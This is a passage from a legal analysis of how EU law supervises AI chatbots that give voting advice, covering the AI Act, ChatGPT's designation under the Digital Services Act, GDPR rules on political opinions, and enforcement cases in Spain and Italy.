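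The transfer also weakens the safeguard in Article 74(8), which keeps national supervision of AI in elections away from authorities that take instructions from ministers. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which is led by politicians under a president elected by the European Parliament. The amendment does not make the AI Office independent of these politicians, even when it examines advice on European elections. Companies can challenge its decisions before the EU's Court of Justice, but a political party that believes the AI Office has treated it unfairly would find it harder to bring a case.

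### What the AI Office can do about products

The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and some others. It can order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data, inspect premises in the EU and require changes. It can also impose fines, and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, so a formal case would end more publicly than the Commission's 2024 questions to Microsoft did.

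So far, there are few rules on voting advice to enforce with these powers, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 and the rules that already apply to products barely cover poor advice.

For products such as ChatGPT that belong to a very large search engine, the assessment should start with the risk assessments, safeguards and audits under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. But under the amendment's recitals, officials can use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI could therefore give the Commission figures on election questions under the Digital Services Act and refuse to let the AI Office use them against it.

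National authorities can still start the process. The European Commission's *Article 75* says that a market surveillance authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and specify the provisions involved. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. If it had received such a request on 21 October 2025, the day of the Dutch test, it could have waited until February 2026 to reply, long after the election.

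In the Netherlands, requests would also pass through the RDI, which the government plans to make the central contact point, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). The data protection authority would prepare the case, and the RDI would forward it to Brussels. The AI Office could then ask the data protection authority to investigate on its behalf or borrow the authority's experts, which would let it use their experience from the 2025 test.

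### ChatGPT, Gemini, Le Chat and small websites

The AI Office supervises the models behind all the products below, but not all the products themselves:

| Product | Who supervises the product under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | OpenAI makes the model and the product, and ChatGPT is a very large search engine |
| Gemini | AI Office | Google makes the model and the product |
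| Le Chat | AI Office | Mistral makes the model and the product |
| Copilot in Bing | AI Office | It is part of a very large search engine |
| A site such as keus.nl | National authority | A separate company, Anthropic, makes the model |

The Commission had not designated Le Chat under the Digital Services Act when the Dutch authority tested it, but the AI Office can supervise it regardless of its size because Mistral makes both the chatbot and the model. The French authorities have no separate power over Le Chat under the AI Act, even though Mistral is based in Paris.

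If Microsoft offers Copilot outside Bing and runs it on OpenAI's models, neither ground for exclusive supervision by the AI Office clearly applies, and a national authority would probably be responsible. Copilot could then have one supervisor when a Dutch voter uses it in Bing and another when a voter asks the same question in a separate app. If Microsoft replaced OpenAI's model with its own, the AI Office would supervise the separate app as well.

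The Dutch data protection authority would be responsible for a site such as keus.nl once the national law takes effect. It could examine the site's sources and test its recommendations, but it might need information about Claude to learn why the site invented parties. If the site counted as high-risk and the authority could not get this information itself, it could ask the AI Office to obtain it from Anthropic. The AI Office would then have 30 days to supply any information it considered relevant.

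## ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, more than ten months after OpenAI had reported enough users to qualify. Much of the delay seems to have come from the legal question of whether a service that writes its own answers can be a search engine. Until the designation, the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act covered Copilot in Bing but not ChatGPT, which far more people used to search the web.

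### From 120.4 to 159.1 million users

Search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. On 21 October 2025, the day the Dutch data protection authority published its chatbot test, OpenAI reported 120.4 million users. Euronews (2025) quoted the company as explaining that this figure counted people who used ChatGPT's search function and "not ChatGPT use as a whole". Even so, the figure was 2.7 times the designation threshold of 45 million.

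The Commission said it was assessing the figures. In a written reply dated 2 February 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament that she aimed to finish by the end of March (Stieffatre, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*). The Commission missed that date and was still undecided when OpenAI reported about 159 million users on 27 April (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The same month, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had to judge language models on a "case-by-case basis" (The News).

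The designation rests on a count of 159.1 million users for the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a page in its help centre, gives 185.6 million for the six months to September, 54% more than a year earlier. The Dutch held parliamentary and then municipal elections while the Commission deliberated, and OpenAI had no duty under the Act to assess how ChatGPT might affect either vote.

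### Does ChatGPT fit the definition?

Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes Article 3(j) of the Act in full. The article defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format" in which they can find the requested information. The definition does not mention links or rankings. If a voter asks ChatGPT which Dutch parties want a higher wealth tax, and it searches the web and writes a paragraph with sources, she has entered a query and received a result.

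This functional argument is based on what a service does for its users. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) supports it with several details. People can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine, and website owners can keep their pages out of its results with the same methods they use for Google. It does not matter that ChatGPT's results leave out some pages, because even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. Recital 119 of the AI Act also describes chatbots as possible search engines if they search the web and combine what they find into a single answer.

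Google and Bing are still search engines even though they now show AI-written answers, so writing answers should not by itself disqualify a service from being classed as one.

*Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) cites as a precedent the Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025, in which the Commission put substance over form in deciding who counted as the provider of the service. The paper also argues that chatbots take readers and income from publishers, and that this supports designation. That argument is less convincing, because designation depends on whether a service meets the definition of a search engine and how many users it has, not on the harm it causes.

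The main objection is that ChatGPT may not be an "intermediary". The Act lists three kinds of intermediary: services that transmit information, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and services that host it for users. Jahangir (2025) reports in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* that Joan Barata, a law scholar at Católica University in Porto, thought ChatGPT fitted none of them. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University adds that under the law an intermediary is expected to be essentially neutral towards other people's content. ChatGPT produces most of its output itself, so when it recommends GroenLinks-PvdA to a voter, there may be no website that makes the same recommendation.

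Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT hosts at least its users' prompts, which it has to store to continue a conversation. Other scholars they cite rely on a 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can lose its status by giving up its neutral position. But that case concerned eBay's protection from liability for its users' listings. It makes sense to deny a company this protection for text its own model wrote, but it would be strange to release the company from assessing risks for the same reason.

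The classification problem also predates chatbots. Legal scholars still disagree about which of the Digital Services Act's three kinds of intermediary a search engine is, but Google Search has been subject to the Act's strictest rules since 2023.

Barata's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in the strict sense. He would distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborated answers, even when the answers are based on a search. Voting advice is an elaborated answer, since the voter receives a recommendation as well as the information behind it. But one reply can contain three facts with sources and a recommendation based on them, and a regulator could hardly examine the facts and ignore the recommendation.

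No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when the Commission made its decision. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their own designations, but OpenAI had not publicly done so by early September, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. A challenge would have been awkward for OpenAI. Its own transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

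### Custom GPTs and the rules for platforms

Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT to be partly an online platform as well, a service that stores its users' content and makes it available to the public. Paying users can create a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents, and publish it for any registered user to find. Someone could offer a voting aid for Waalwijk this way without building a website like Mark Keus's keus.nl. OpenAI's position would then resemble YouTube's when a user uploads a video.

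The Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. OpenAI does not publish how many people use custom GPTs, so it would have been difficult to show that they have 45 million users. However, OpenAI offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies only to hosting services, so the company seems to accept that part of its service is hosting.

Whether ChatGPT is classed as a search engine or a platform would matter most if OpenAI removed a custom voting aid, because platforms, unlike search engines, must give users a way to complain about such decisions. The classification matters less for assessing election risks, because custom GPTs are part of ChatGPT and OpenAI can hardly assess the service without them.

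### The whole chatbot or only its search function

The user figures covered only ChatGPT search, but the Commission designated "ChatGPT". The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". The Commission says it can now investigate the functionalities behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system". The Commission does not say whether the duties also cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching.

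Bassini, writing in Il Sole 24 Ore, considers it an open question whether the designation covers ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision does not separate ChatGPT's functions, and argue that the chat function could in any case count as a related system. They compare the decision with the one on Snapchat, in which the Commission designated the social network but not the messaging. This comparison could also support the opposite view, that the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that met the definition of a search engine.

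Whether the designation covers only search matters a great deal for voting advice. ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, and the German survey by the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW suggests that chatbots search less often for follow-up questions. If the designation covered only search, a voter's question about housing policy could fall under Articles 34 and 35, while her next question, about which party to choose, could fall outside them. OpenAI would also have a reason to let ChatGPT search less often. Voters would then get more answers produced without a search, which are the most likely to give outdated positions and leave out local parties.

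Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine when it has no web access stretches the definition too far. Without that access, it generates answers from its parameters rather than by searching websites, and it usually cannot identify the sources of those answers. Lorente and Gardhouse would still classify it as a search engine. They argue that a model trained on much of the internet retrieves facts from its parameters in a way that resembles looking them up in an index.

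The Commission does not need that argument, because Article 34 covers the design of a service and its related systems. The choice between searching and answering from memory is part of ChatGPT's design, and the same model writes the answer in both cases. The broad reading is therefore more convincing. But until the Commission applies it or a court confirms it, OpenAI could submit a risk assessment that covers only search and argue that this is enough.

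### What OpenAI must do, and by when

The stricter duties apply four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. If it notified OpenAI on 31 August, this period ends on 31 December 2026. CyberInsider also gives the end of December as the deadline, and the European Commission writes "by January 2027". The Next Web and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) give the end of November, but that would be only three months after notification. In early December, OpenAI therefore still had a few weeks to comply.

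After the deadline, it must:

- assess and reduce the systemic risks of ChatGPT, as Articles 34 and 35 require
- pay for an independent audit every year, by an auditor it selects
- give approved researchers access to internal data
- offer at least one recommender system that does not use profiling
- publish a repository of the advertisements it shows
- report on its content moderation twice a year
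- set up a compliance department that is independent of the rest of the business.

Lawmakers wrote several of these duties for feeds and lists of links. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) discusses the duty on recommender systems in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. When ChatGPT searches, an algorithm selects the sources, but users see a single text and cannot easily tell which source influenced it most. She considers ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations a form of profiling, so letting users switch it off might satisfy the rule. Yet people also reveal their political leanings within a conversation, and ChatGPT uses that information in its next answer.

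The rule can hardly require ChatGPT to ignore what a voter has just said, because no assistant could then match her to a party. It would be more useful against influence she does not notice. For instance, if she complained about her taxes in March and asked for neutral information about the parties in October, ChatGPT might describe them in a way that suits her old complaint. With memory off, that complaint would at least not affect the answer.

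Access to data may help more, because outsiders have so far had to guess how many people ask ChatGPT for voting advice and what it tells them. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and the company's measures against them. Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam told Jahangir that this data might include training data or model weights, if researchers need them. AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study whether the AI summaries in Google Search harm news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

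Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This right is less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. It could still be useful if it allowed researchers to send ChatGPT questions automatically. In 2023, Microsoft's barriers against automated access prevented AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics from asking Bing Chat most of their questions. It is unclear whether an answer that ChatGPT writes on request counts as publicly accessible data.

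OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by the deadline, but it does not have to publish it until three months after it receives the auditor's report. The first group of very large services published theirs about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear in spring 2028, a year after the next French presidential election. The Commission can see the assessment much earlier.

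### An electoral risk assessment for a chatbot

OpenAI has few examples to follow, because ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot the Commission has designated. Mathias Vermeulen, policy director at the consultancy AWO, warned in Jahangir's article that the company could not just repeat what it was already doing and that "bias tests" would not be enough. Such tests often check whether a model's answers lean left or right. The Act also requires OpenAI to consider how people use ChatGPT and how likely and how serious any harm would be.

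The assessment would first have to estimate how many voters are affected. OpenAI could take a sample of conversations from the weeks before an election, remove the names, and count how many ask about voting procedure, about party positions or for a recommendation. Even if only 1% of ChatGPT's 185.6 million EU search users asked for voting advice in the month before a European election, almost 1.9 million people would receive it.

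OpenAI would then have to measure the errors for each kind of question. A wrong polling date is serious even if it is rare. OpenAI should report results for recommendations separately for each party's supporters. It should run these tests in every official EU language, with and without web search, and with short questions like those people really ask.

The format of the answer is a risk too. A traditional search engine shows several sources, whereas ChatGPT gives one coherent answer, which Lorente and Gardhouse believe discourages people from comparing and checking. OpenAI could test this by showing some users one party and others the three best matches with links to their manifestos, and recording how many users open a link. If the second format led more people to check, OpenAI would have a reason to adopt it.

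Article 35 leaves the choice of measures to OpenAI. The company could have ChatGPT refuse to recommend parties, refer voters to StemWijzer or use a verified database of party positions. It should show that the measure it chooses works, because its earlier instruction not to recommend candidates often failed. OpenAI would also need to assess the effects of refusals, which could leave people who know little about politics without any help.

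The most difficult requirement may be keeping the assessment up to date. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that generative AI changes much faster than traditional online services. If OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model two weeks before an election, the earlier test results would apply to a model that voters no longer used. The Act requires a new assessment only before the launch of "functionalities" with a critical effect on the risks, and OpenAI could argue that a new model is not a new functionality. But a new model can change ChatGPT's answers about every party, so the Commission should insist on at least a short election test before each replacement.

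### The Commission, Ireland and the other coordinators

The Commission now supervises ChatGPT together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the service in the EU. As with other very large services, the Commission alone enforces the duties on systemic risks, and the Irish regulator can enforce the general rules.

The Dutch ACM is the home coordinator for Reddit and Roblox, which are established in the Netherlands, but not for ChatGPT. If a Dutch voter complains about ChatGPT's advice, the ACM will still have to forward the complaint to the Irish regulator. From January 2027, however, the complaint could help to show a breach. A single bad recommendation will remain legal, but a hundred similar complaints could suggest that OpenAI had overlooked a risk. The ACM can also send its own evidence to the European Commission, and so could the Dutch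 data protection authority if it repeated its test.

The Commission will probably be slow. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi estimate that investigations under the Act typically take 18 to 24 months. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027, it would reach a decision between the summer of 2028 and January 2029. Most member states hold at least one important election in a period that long.

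The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. According to Verfassungsblog, that government considers enforcement of the Act discriminatory and has imposed visa bans on Europeans involved in tech regulation, including the former commissioner Thierry Breton. A case about what an American chatbot tells European voters would be an obvious target for such pressure, and the Commission is a political body without an independent enforcement agency.

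### Google, Grok and the assistants without a designation

The designation closed the largest gap in the Act's coverage of assistants, but voters who ask two similar products the same question can still have very different legal protection. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) distinguishes assistants embedded in a search engine, such as Copilot in Bing, from partly integrated ones such as Gemini and standalone ones such as ChatGPT. It found that different rules applied to the three types, although they do much the same job. ChatGPT had the fewest duties at the time, but Gemini's position is now the least clear.

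Google has to assess the AI summaries in Google Search because they are part of a designated search engine. The Gemini app has no designation of its own, but it may count as a system related to Google Search. Google's marketing supports that argument by describing Gemini as "grounded in Google Search", a phrase quoted by Çetin and colleagues. The Commission could also designate Gemini separately, for the same reasons as ChatGPT, if enough people in the EU use it to search the web. Until the Commission either treats Gemini as related to Google Search or designates it separately, Google can maintain that Articles 34 and 35 cover the search summaries but not the app.

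Grok comes under the Act through X, which the Commission designated as a very large platform in 2023. A Commission official told Stieffatre that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if the chatbot had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Grok needs no designation of its own when people use it on X. X's designation does not mention Grok's separate app and website, so to cover them the Commission would have to argue that they are related systems.

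On X, users can mention Grok in a post and receive a public reply. Other users can read any voting advice in these replies, and researchers can collect it without access to private conversations. Grok also draws on posts from X, so a campaign that floods the platform with messages about a party might influence Grok's replies about that party. X's risk assessment should cover both the spread of voting advice through public replies and this kind of manipulation.

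The Commission has already opened a case about Grok, though voting advice is not among its stated subjects. On 26 January 2026 it began formal proceedings on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. The main concern was sexualised images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. The Commission also extended an older case to cover X's plan to let Grok's technology select the posts users see. The new case still matters for elections because one charge is that X did not send the Commission a risk assessment before introducing the new functions. If the Commission proves this, it can demand such an assessment beforehand from any designated service that adds an assistant shortly before a vote.

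Claude, Le Chat and Perplexity have not been designated. If they count as search engines, their providers have to publish user numbers and follow the general rules, but they do not have to assess risks to elections. Perplexity searches the web for nearly every answer, so it fits the definition of a search engine in Article 3(j) better than ChatGPT does, but it has fewer duties because it is smaller. The law firm Burges Salmon expects providers of other assistants with web search to study the decision closely (*When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*), and Virkkunen has said the Commission "will not hesitate" to designate more services.

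| Assistant | Status under the Digital Services Act | Must its provider assess risks to elections? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Bing | Part of a designated search engine | Yes |
| AI summaries in Google Search | Part of a designated search engine | Yes |
| Grok on X | Part of a designated platform | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Designated on 31 August 2026 | Yes, from the turn of the year; unclear for answers without a web search |
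| Gemini app | Not designated; possibly a system related to Google Search | Unclear |
| Grok's own app and website | Not designated; possibly systems related to X | Unclear |
| Claude, Le Chat, Perplexity | Not designated | No |

The threshold of 45 million users suits European elections better than national ones. It equals about a tenth of the EU's population, and users count towards it wherever in the EU they live. If Le Chat had 20 million users in France and few elsewhere, it would be far below the threshold, although its users could make up some 40% of the French electorate. An assistant that only Dutch people used could never reach the threshold, because the Netherlands has 18 million inhabitants. The Commission cannot lower the number for a particular country, so a chatbot popular in one country could advise a large share of its voters without anyone having to assess the risk under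 the Digital Services Act.

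## Political opinions as personal data, and the political advertising rules

The GDPR has no threshold of 45 million users, so it applies to ChatGPT, to a smaller assistant such as Le Chat and to a one-man website such as keus.nl whenever they process information about an identifiable person. A voter who explains her political views to get advice gives the provider some of the most strictly protected data in European law. However, the GDPR does much less to regulate the quality of the advice.

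### The ban in Article 9 and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, unless one of ten exceptions applies. A company also needs one of the six ordinary legal grounds in Article 6, such as a contract with the user or a legitimate interest. Article 9 has no exception for contracts or legitimate interests, so a company can have a valid contract with a voter and still lack permission to process what she tells it about immigration.

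Five of the exceptions could be relevant to voting advice:

| Exception | Could the provider of a chatbot use it? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Yes, if it asks clearly, for a specific purpose, and lets the user change her mind |
| The person has manifestly made the opinion public | Only if she meant everyone to see it, as in a public post addressed to Grok on X |
| Substantial public interest | Only if EU or national law provides for it and includes safeguards |
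| Parties and other non-profit bodies with a political aim | Only for their members, former members and regular contacts |
| Research and statistics | Only on the basis of a law, and for studies rather than advice |

Explicit consent is the only realistic legal basis for most assistants to use a voter's political opinions. It requires a clear statement that she agrees to a particular use of her data, and accepting general terms of service is not enough. A company could argue that she consents by typing her opinions into the chat, since nobody forces her to, but typing them is not a clear statement of agreement. An assistant could meet the requirement by asking, before it recommends a party, whether it may use her political views for that answer.

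A request for consent is easy to add to a voting aid, where every user reveals political opinions. It is harder to add to a general-purpose assistant, because people also reveal political opinions when they ask for help with a letter to a member of parliament or a speech for a trade union. A strict reading of Article 9 would require consent in all these conversations. The two best-known enforcement cases, in Spain and Italy, did not settle whether that reading is correct.

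### Chat history, training and inferred opinions

A voter who consents to a chatbot using her political views to answer one question has not consented to every later use of the conversation. If ChatGPT's memory carries those views into another conversation, she needs to have agreed to that too. The GDPR also prohibits keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The voter can ask the company for a copy of her data, withdraw her consent and have the data deleted.

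Storing conversations even briefly can expose a user's political views. On 20 March 2023, a software error showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. A title such as "Party for lower taxes and less immigration" would have revealed political preferences. The error also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. The Italian data protection authority (the Garante) opened its case against OpenAI because of this leak.

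Training is another separate purpose. Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which ended the Italian investigation, reports OpenAI's account of how it handled conversations. OpenAI said its legal basis was its contract with users for providing ChatGPT, and legitimate interest for training its models. It said it separated conversations from users' accounts and filtered out personal identifiers before training, and that people then checked that no identifiable or sensitive information remained. Users could also object to this use of their conversations.

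Even if these steps work perfectly and the model learns from a political opinion without the identity of the person who holds it, the company still has to process the identifiable conversation to remove the name, and a legitimate interest does not satisfy Article 9. OpenAI also told the Garante that it had warned users not to enter sensitive information. A warning may reduce the amount of such data, but it does not permit the company to process what people still enter.

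EU lawmakers may relax these rules. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes two proposed changes to the GDPR. One would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The other would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data, including political views, that end up in training sets. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the text can still change.

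The second change would help a company whose training data contain political opinions it did not set out to collect. It would be a weaker basis for a service that asks voters for their opinions so that it can match them to a party, and such a service would be wise to keep asking for consent.

Article 9 also covers opinions that a company infers. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that data are sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive information from them. The case concerned the names of officials' partners, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a voter who asks for fewer flights, a wealth tax and more nature protection reveals her political leaning without naming a party. A single question about the AfD's pension policy reveals much less, because a journalist, a student or an opponent might ask it too.

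### Biased advice and the accuracy principle

Suppose an assistant asks for explicit consent, deletes the conversation afterwards and never uses it for training, but recommends the PVV to a voter whose views match the CDA's. The company has probably complied with the GDPR, because the regulation protects people against misuse of their data and a poor recommendation is not in itself misuse.

The accuracy principle in Article 5 seems more promising, but it covers only data about people, not organisations such as political parties. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase errors. When Bing Chat wrongly named Volker Bouffier as a lead candidate in 2023, the error was about a person. If it had instead said that his party, the CDU, wanted to abolish the state pension, neither Bouffier nor the CDU could have used the principle to correct it.

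Data protection law gives a candidate a remedy when an assistant invents a scandal about her, but it does not give her party one when the assistant invents a policy. In 2023 the Garante objected that ChatGPT could give a false picture of individuals, and it ordered OpenAI to let them have errors corrected or, where that was technically impossible, their data erased. OpenAI pointed to its warnings about mistakes. A joint taskforce of European data protection authorities found such warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

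The voter herself could use the principle in one situation. If the assistant once recommended the PVV to her and therefore stores a note that she supports the party, that note is personal data about her, and she can demand a correction if it is wrong. A correction would not improve the original recommendation, but it could keep the same mistake from influencing later answers.

A lawyer might also rely on the requirement that companies process data fairly, which the authorities interpret as ruling out processing that misleads people or harms them without justification. This argument would be strongest if a company knew that its assistant hardly ever recommended the CDA, hid this and still invited voters to share their views. For ordinary errors, the argument goes too far, because it would turn every bad suggestion based on someone's tastes into a privacy case and require the authority to decide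 which party the assistant should have recommended to the voter.

The GDPR's limits on automated decisions are unlikely to help either. They apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan, but a voter who receives advice still decides for herself how to vote.

### Spain's order against Meta

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, has shown that an authority can act quickly when an election feature does involve personal data. Meta planned two features to remind Facebook and Instagram users of the June 2024 European Parliament elections and link them to official information. In Spain, one of these was due to run from 30 May until the vote on 9 June.

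The Irish authority, which is the lead regulator for Meta, told its counterparts about the plan on 28 February. According to AEPD's *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional* (2024), the Spanish authority sent the Irish authority questions on 22 April and asked whether it was investigating. The Irish authority passed the questions to Meta and forwarded the company's answers a week later, but did not say whether it had examined the plan itself. On 31 May, the Spanish authority announced that it had ordered Meta to suspend both features in Spain. Meta had 72 hours to confirm that it had done so.

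The order gives three grounds. First, Meta had no valid legal basis. It relied on its contract with users, but the AEPD said election reminders were not necessary for a commercial social network. Second, Meta wanted too much data. It planned to select voters by the city in their profile and their IP address, although the right to vote in these elections depends on nationality. This would have included foreigners living in Spain and missed Spaniards abroad. Meta also wanted to record how people interacted with the reminders. Third, Meta had not justified how long it would store the data.

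The AEPD's first ground was broader than necessary. It argued that free elections are a public interest and therefore incompatible with the purpose of a private contract. Taken literally, this would also prevent a company from relying on a contract when a voter asks its chatbot for election information. The necessity argument is better, because nobody had asked Meta for the reminders and Meta could have shown them without recording who clicked.

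The public version of the order, which is partly redacted, does not rely on Article 9. A source at Meta told Lexology Pro that the features contained no information about how people vote (*Spain blocks Meta election tools*, 2024). A chatbot that gives voting advice would be in a weaker position, because it has to learn the user's political views to give that advice.

Meta disagreed with the AEPD but complied, according to VOI's *Spanish Data Watchdog Orders Suspension Of Meta Products For European Elections*. The order could last at most three months (AEPD, 2024), but it only had to last until 9 June. By 3 June, Spain had not asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to make the measure permanent.

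The AEPD's order therefore achieved its aim, but it also stopped a feature that directed users to official information, which the Commission's election guidelines, published two months earlier, had encouraged platforms to do. Meta could have satisfied both the AEPD and the guidelines with a simpler reminder, but it had hardly any time to redesign the feature. An authority that wants to block a chatbot's election feature should ask what voters will use instead.

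### Why the Irish authority usually leads

Spain needed an urgent order because the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule normally puts a single authority in charge of a cross-border case, the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. That authority investigates, sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned and must take their objections into account. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board decides.

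The Irish data protection authority has been the lead authority for ChatGPT since 15 February 2024, and it also leads for Google and Meta, which are based in Dublin too. The French authority leads for Mistral, and the Dutch authority would have been responsible for keus.nl. If a Dutch voter complains that ChatGPT kept her political opinions without permission, the Dutch authority receives the complaint, but the Irish authority normally investigates it. The Irish data protection authority is separate from the Irish media regulator, which handles complaints under the Digital Services Act.

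There are three ways around the rule:

- Under Article 56(2), a national authority can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects only people there.
- Under Article 66, it can take urgent measures for up to three months on its own territory, as Spain did.
- It can act if the lead authority decides not to handle the case.

The first exception might suit a national election. If OpenAI added a feature for the Dutch provincial elections that stored each user's best match, the feature might substantially affect only people in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority would still have to inform the Irish one, which would then have three weeks to decide whether to take over the case. The exception would be difficult to apply to a company that uses the same system throughout the EU.

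Article 66 is faster, but an authority has to show that people's rights need urgent protection. In Spain, the AEPD could point to a starting date and a planned collection of data. An authority would find it easier to show urgency for a new memory function due to launch a week before an election than for an assistant that had stored political opinions for two years.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

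In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU that counted under the one-stop-shop rule, so every national authority could act and Italy did not need an exception. On 30 March, ten days after the leak, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions.

OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object, and ask users for their age. It also had to justify training on users' data by consent or legitimate interest instead of its contract with them, and it chose legitimate interest. By 28 April it had reported meeting the first seven conditions. This was one of the fastest changes a European authority has obtained from a chatbot provider.

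The final decision took until 2 November 2024. The Garante imposed a fine of €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's turnover in 2023:

| Breach found by the Garante | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis before training began, poor information for the people concerned, and no age checks | €9 million |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the leak | €320,000 |
| Failure to carry out the public information campaign it had ordered | €5.68 million |

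The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before it started training on conversations. It did not rule that such training was always unlawful. The Garante noted that the data probably included special categories, which made the breaches more serious, but it did not find a separate breach of Article 9. It sent the question of accuracy to Ireland because ChatGPT was still producing false statements about people.

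OpenAI challenged the fine, and in March 2025 the court in Rome suspended it on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante had lost its competence in February 2024, when the Irish authority became the lead authority. The Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024, but should have transferred them to Ireland as soon as the Irish authority took the lead.

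The Garante had argued that it could keep cases about breaches that had ended by then and transfer only those about continuing breaches. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and said it would require an authority to examine the merits before knowing whether it was allowed to handle the case. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if no authority has taken a final decision. It also noted that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

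PPC Land emphasises that the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judgment therefore does not show that OpenAI's training on conversations was lawful. But the judgment removed what Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe, and no court has provided guidance on the underlying questions in its place.

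Christakis and Monga (2026) object in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judgment could leave some breaches without any competent authority. The Irish authority's role comes from OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, and they doubt that this role extends to conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and is under investigation by about a dozen authorities. If DeepSeek opened an office in one member state a month before the first fine, every pending case against it could collapse.

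The court was reasonably concerned about several authorities claiming the same case, but its solution is risky if Ireland cannot take over the earlier breaches. The risk is greater around elections because a foreign company could launch an assistant in the weeks before a vote, collect political opinions unlawfully, stop afterwards and then open an office in Dublin. Christakis and Monga think the question may have to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

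The quick, temporary measures in Italy and Spain both changed what companies did, while the large fine did not stand. Since February 2024, however, Italy would also have to show urgency before acting alone against ChatGPT.

### Unpaid advice and political advertising

Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on political advertising, deals with influence on voters more directly than the GDPR does. It has applied since 10 October 2025, 19 days before the Dutch parliamentary election. A message counts as political advertising if it comes from or on behalf of a political actor, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message also counts if it is both likely and designed to influence a vote. In either case, someone normally pays for the message, produces it in-house or spreads it as part of a campaign.

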